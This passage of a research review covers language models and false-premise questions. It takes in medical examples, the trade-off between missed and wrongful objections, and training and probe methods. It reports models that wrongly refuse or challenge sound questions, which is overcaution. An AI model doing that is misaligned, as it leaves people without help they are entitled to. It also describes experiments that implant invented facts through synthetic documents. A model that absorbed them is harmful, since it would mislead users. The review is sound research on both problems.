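In an example from Zhu and colleagues, someone asks what to expect for a 70-year-old mother with advanced lymphoma whose companions have told her she will get no treatment. The model describes palliative care. But lymphoma is sometimes curable even at an advanced stage, so the answer could lead the family to give up treatment that might work. The best model that Zhu and colleagues tested in 2025, Gemini 1.5 Pro, fully corrected 27% of such false premises. They had kept questions that models got wrong, so the rate for ordinary patients' questions could be much higher.

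Wang and colleagues acknowledge that false premises may also be more common in medicine. *MedRedFlag* (2026) contains 1,103 questions from patients with 1,875 false assumptions, an average of 1.7 each. It includes only questions whose assumptions a physician had corrected, so it doesn't show how common false assumptions are among patients' questions in general.

Wrong objections can be harmful too. The physicians who reviewed Cancer-Myth rejected some drafts in which the intended correction was that surgery is not the only option, even though a doctor had already decided on surgery for the patient. A model that raised this objection could undermine a sound treatment plan.

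Suppose that missing a false premise costs *M* and wrongly objecting costs *W*. If the probability that the premise is false is *q*, objecting has the lower expected cost when *q*·*M* > (1 − *q*)·*W*, or

*q* > *W*/(*W* + *M*).

If rejecting a true premise and accepting a false one are equally bad, a model should object when the premise is more likely false than true. If accepting a false premise is nine times as bad, the model should object whenever the probability that the premise is false is above 10%.

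Which error does more harm also varies between tasks for the same robot. If it wrongly declines to fetch a mug, the user may only have to ask again, whereas acting on a false premise near a hot stove could injure someone. But if a navigation agent reports NOT-FOUND before searching the room, the user may go without something important, such as medicine.

### Reducing wrong objections

Mixing ordinary questions into the training data made Hu and colleagues' model object to far fewer of them. But this was not enough in the cancer experiment, where the training data included the same kind of general questions and the model still rejected every sound question about cancer. The ordinary questions need to cover the same subjects as the false-premise ones, and even that may not be enough, since some TIDE-trained image models still declined about a quarter of valid questions.

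Including true premises on the same subject seems to help. When Wang and colleagues optimised Gemini's prompt only on false-premise cancer questions, Gemini fully corrected 97% of false premises without passages but got a perfect score on only 21% of the sound questions. Optimising on both kinds changed these figures to 50% and 96%, compared with 29% and 100% for direct answering. On CREPE, the method's weighted score without passages was 4.56, lower than the 4.85 for direct answering.

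The examples also need to be paired with the right answers. In *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists*, Yin (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B to judge whether the available evidence supports a causal claim. The model had to notice problems such as confounding, in which a third factor explains an apparent effect. When told simply to act on a faulty analysis, it refused in all 40 cases after training, compared with 25% before. Its wrongful refusals fell from 8.9% to 1.1% of 281 sound claims. A control model trained the same way, but with the claims and answers scrambled, wrongly refused 91.1% of sound claims.

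Training can therefore reduce both kinds of error at once. However, Yin's model may not have learned to examine the evidence. Of the 281 sound claims, 276 came from the same distribution as the training data, so the model may have recognised familiar patterns. It almost never checked the numbers in an analysis, even when it refused correctly.

Correcting a model only where it makes mistakes can teach it to overcorrect. *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* (2026) describes an experiment with a model that wrongly left out the element equal to *n* when counting up to a limit *n*. Every correction raised its count by one. The model then began to overcount when no element equalled *n*, where its old rule gave the right answer. In one run, the share of such overcounts rose from 7% to 46% over six rounds of training. The model overcorrected in all four runs for this belief, but not for another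 belief with equally one-sided corrections. A developer can guard against overcorrection by including cases in which the model was already right.

Another remedy is to adjust how readily a trained model objects, but on its own this only reduces one error by increasing the other, as it did with TIDE. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, asked Llama-3.1-8B 120 false-premise and 120 sound questions from CREPE. With an ordinary prompt, the model explicitly challenged none of the false premises. When told to point out false assumptions, it challenged 74% of the false premises but also 57% of the sound questions. In one reply, it denied that Neosporin, an antibiotic ointment, is an antibiotic.

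Wagner then trained a probe, a simple classifier that estimates from the model's internal activations whether a premise is false. Only the 35% of questions that looked most doubtful to the probe got the prompt about false assumptions:

| Which questions get the prompt | False premises challenged (%) | Sound questions challenged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 74 | 57 |
| A random 35% | 26 | 20 |
| The 35% that the probe selects | 42 | 14 |

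Selecting questions with the probe leads to more challenges to false premises and fewer to sound questions than random selection does, so the probe does more than move the threshold. But most of the challenges would still be mistaken in ordinary use. If 13% of questions have false premises, 1,000 questions would lead to about 55 justified challenges and 122 unjustified ones. Using the prompt on every question would lead to about 96 justified challenges and 496 unjustified ones.

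A justified challenge can also contain a wrong correction. When the prompt was added to every question, an automatic check confirmed a correct challenge for only 47% of the false-premise questions. The check misses some good paraphrases, so the true figure is probably higher.

Wagner's measurements also suggest how much of the probe's success could come from wording. Each score is the probability that a classifier ranks a random false-premise question as more doubtful than a random sound one, so guessing would score 50%. On CREPE, a classifier that used only the words of the question scored 59%, and probes of the five models' activations scored 69–78%, depending on the model and the type of probe. Asking the models directly whether the premise was sound gave at most 67%. The activations therefore seem to contain some information about premises that neither the wording nor the models' own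 verdicts reveal. A high score on SelfAware is much weaker evidence of such information, because its answerable and unanswerable questions come from different sources and the words alone scored 87%.

### Learning a claim from text that calls it false

False-premise training data also repeat false claims. A developer might worry that a model will remember the claim and forget the correction.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, studied this with invented facts. For each fact, they had a language model write many documents that treated it as true, then fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents and 40,000 ordinary web texts. The facts ranged from plausible ones, such as a golfer's rejection of an offer, to obvious falsehoods, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. They then tested whether the model's answers agreed with the invented fact or the real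 one.

In some experiments, Slocum and colleagues put a warning at the top of every document. One version described the document as synthetic and meant to make models believe something false, and another also listed the false parts. The warnings weakened the model's acceptance of the obvious falsehoods but had little or no effect on the more plausible claims. The model could identify the documents as false when asked, so it had not simply failed to understand the warning.

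Training on conversations instead of documents had much the same result. A warning in the user's message or the assistant's reply again reduced acceptance of only the obvious falsehoods. The model did not absorb the claims when each conversation included an instruction that the facts were false and that the model had to pretend they were true. Without that instruction, the model then answered according to the real facts.

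These results probably don't carry over fully to short questions with rebuttals. In Slocum and colleagues' conversations, the assistant went on to support the claim after the warning, and training covered both speakers' words. In false-premise data, the assistant denies the claim. If training covers only the assistant's reply, as in IVA, the model never learns to produce the false premise in the question. FalseQA also repeats each claim far less, because its training pairs are spread over many claims. Its premises are obviously false, and warnings worked best for claims of that kind.

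The risk is greater when the premise is plausible, when the reply declines without stating the truth, and when the example is mislabelled, so the reply is wrong.

A developer could test for this by directly asking the model about each claim before and after training, and by giving it tasks that depend on the claim. The two tests can give different results. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on false information. When asked directly, the models chose the false answer in 95.8–100% of cases. In a game that depended on the same facts, they chose it only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than models trained on matching true information. Training on corrections restored the right answers to direct questions, but not the decisions that depended on them.
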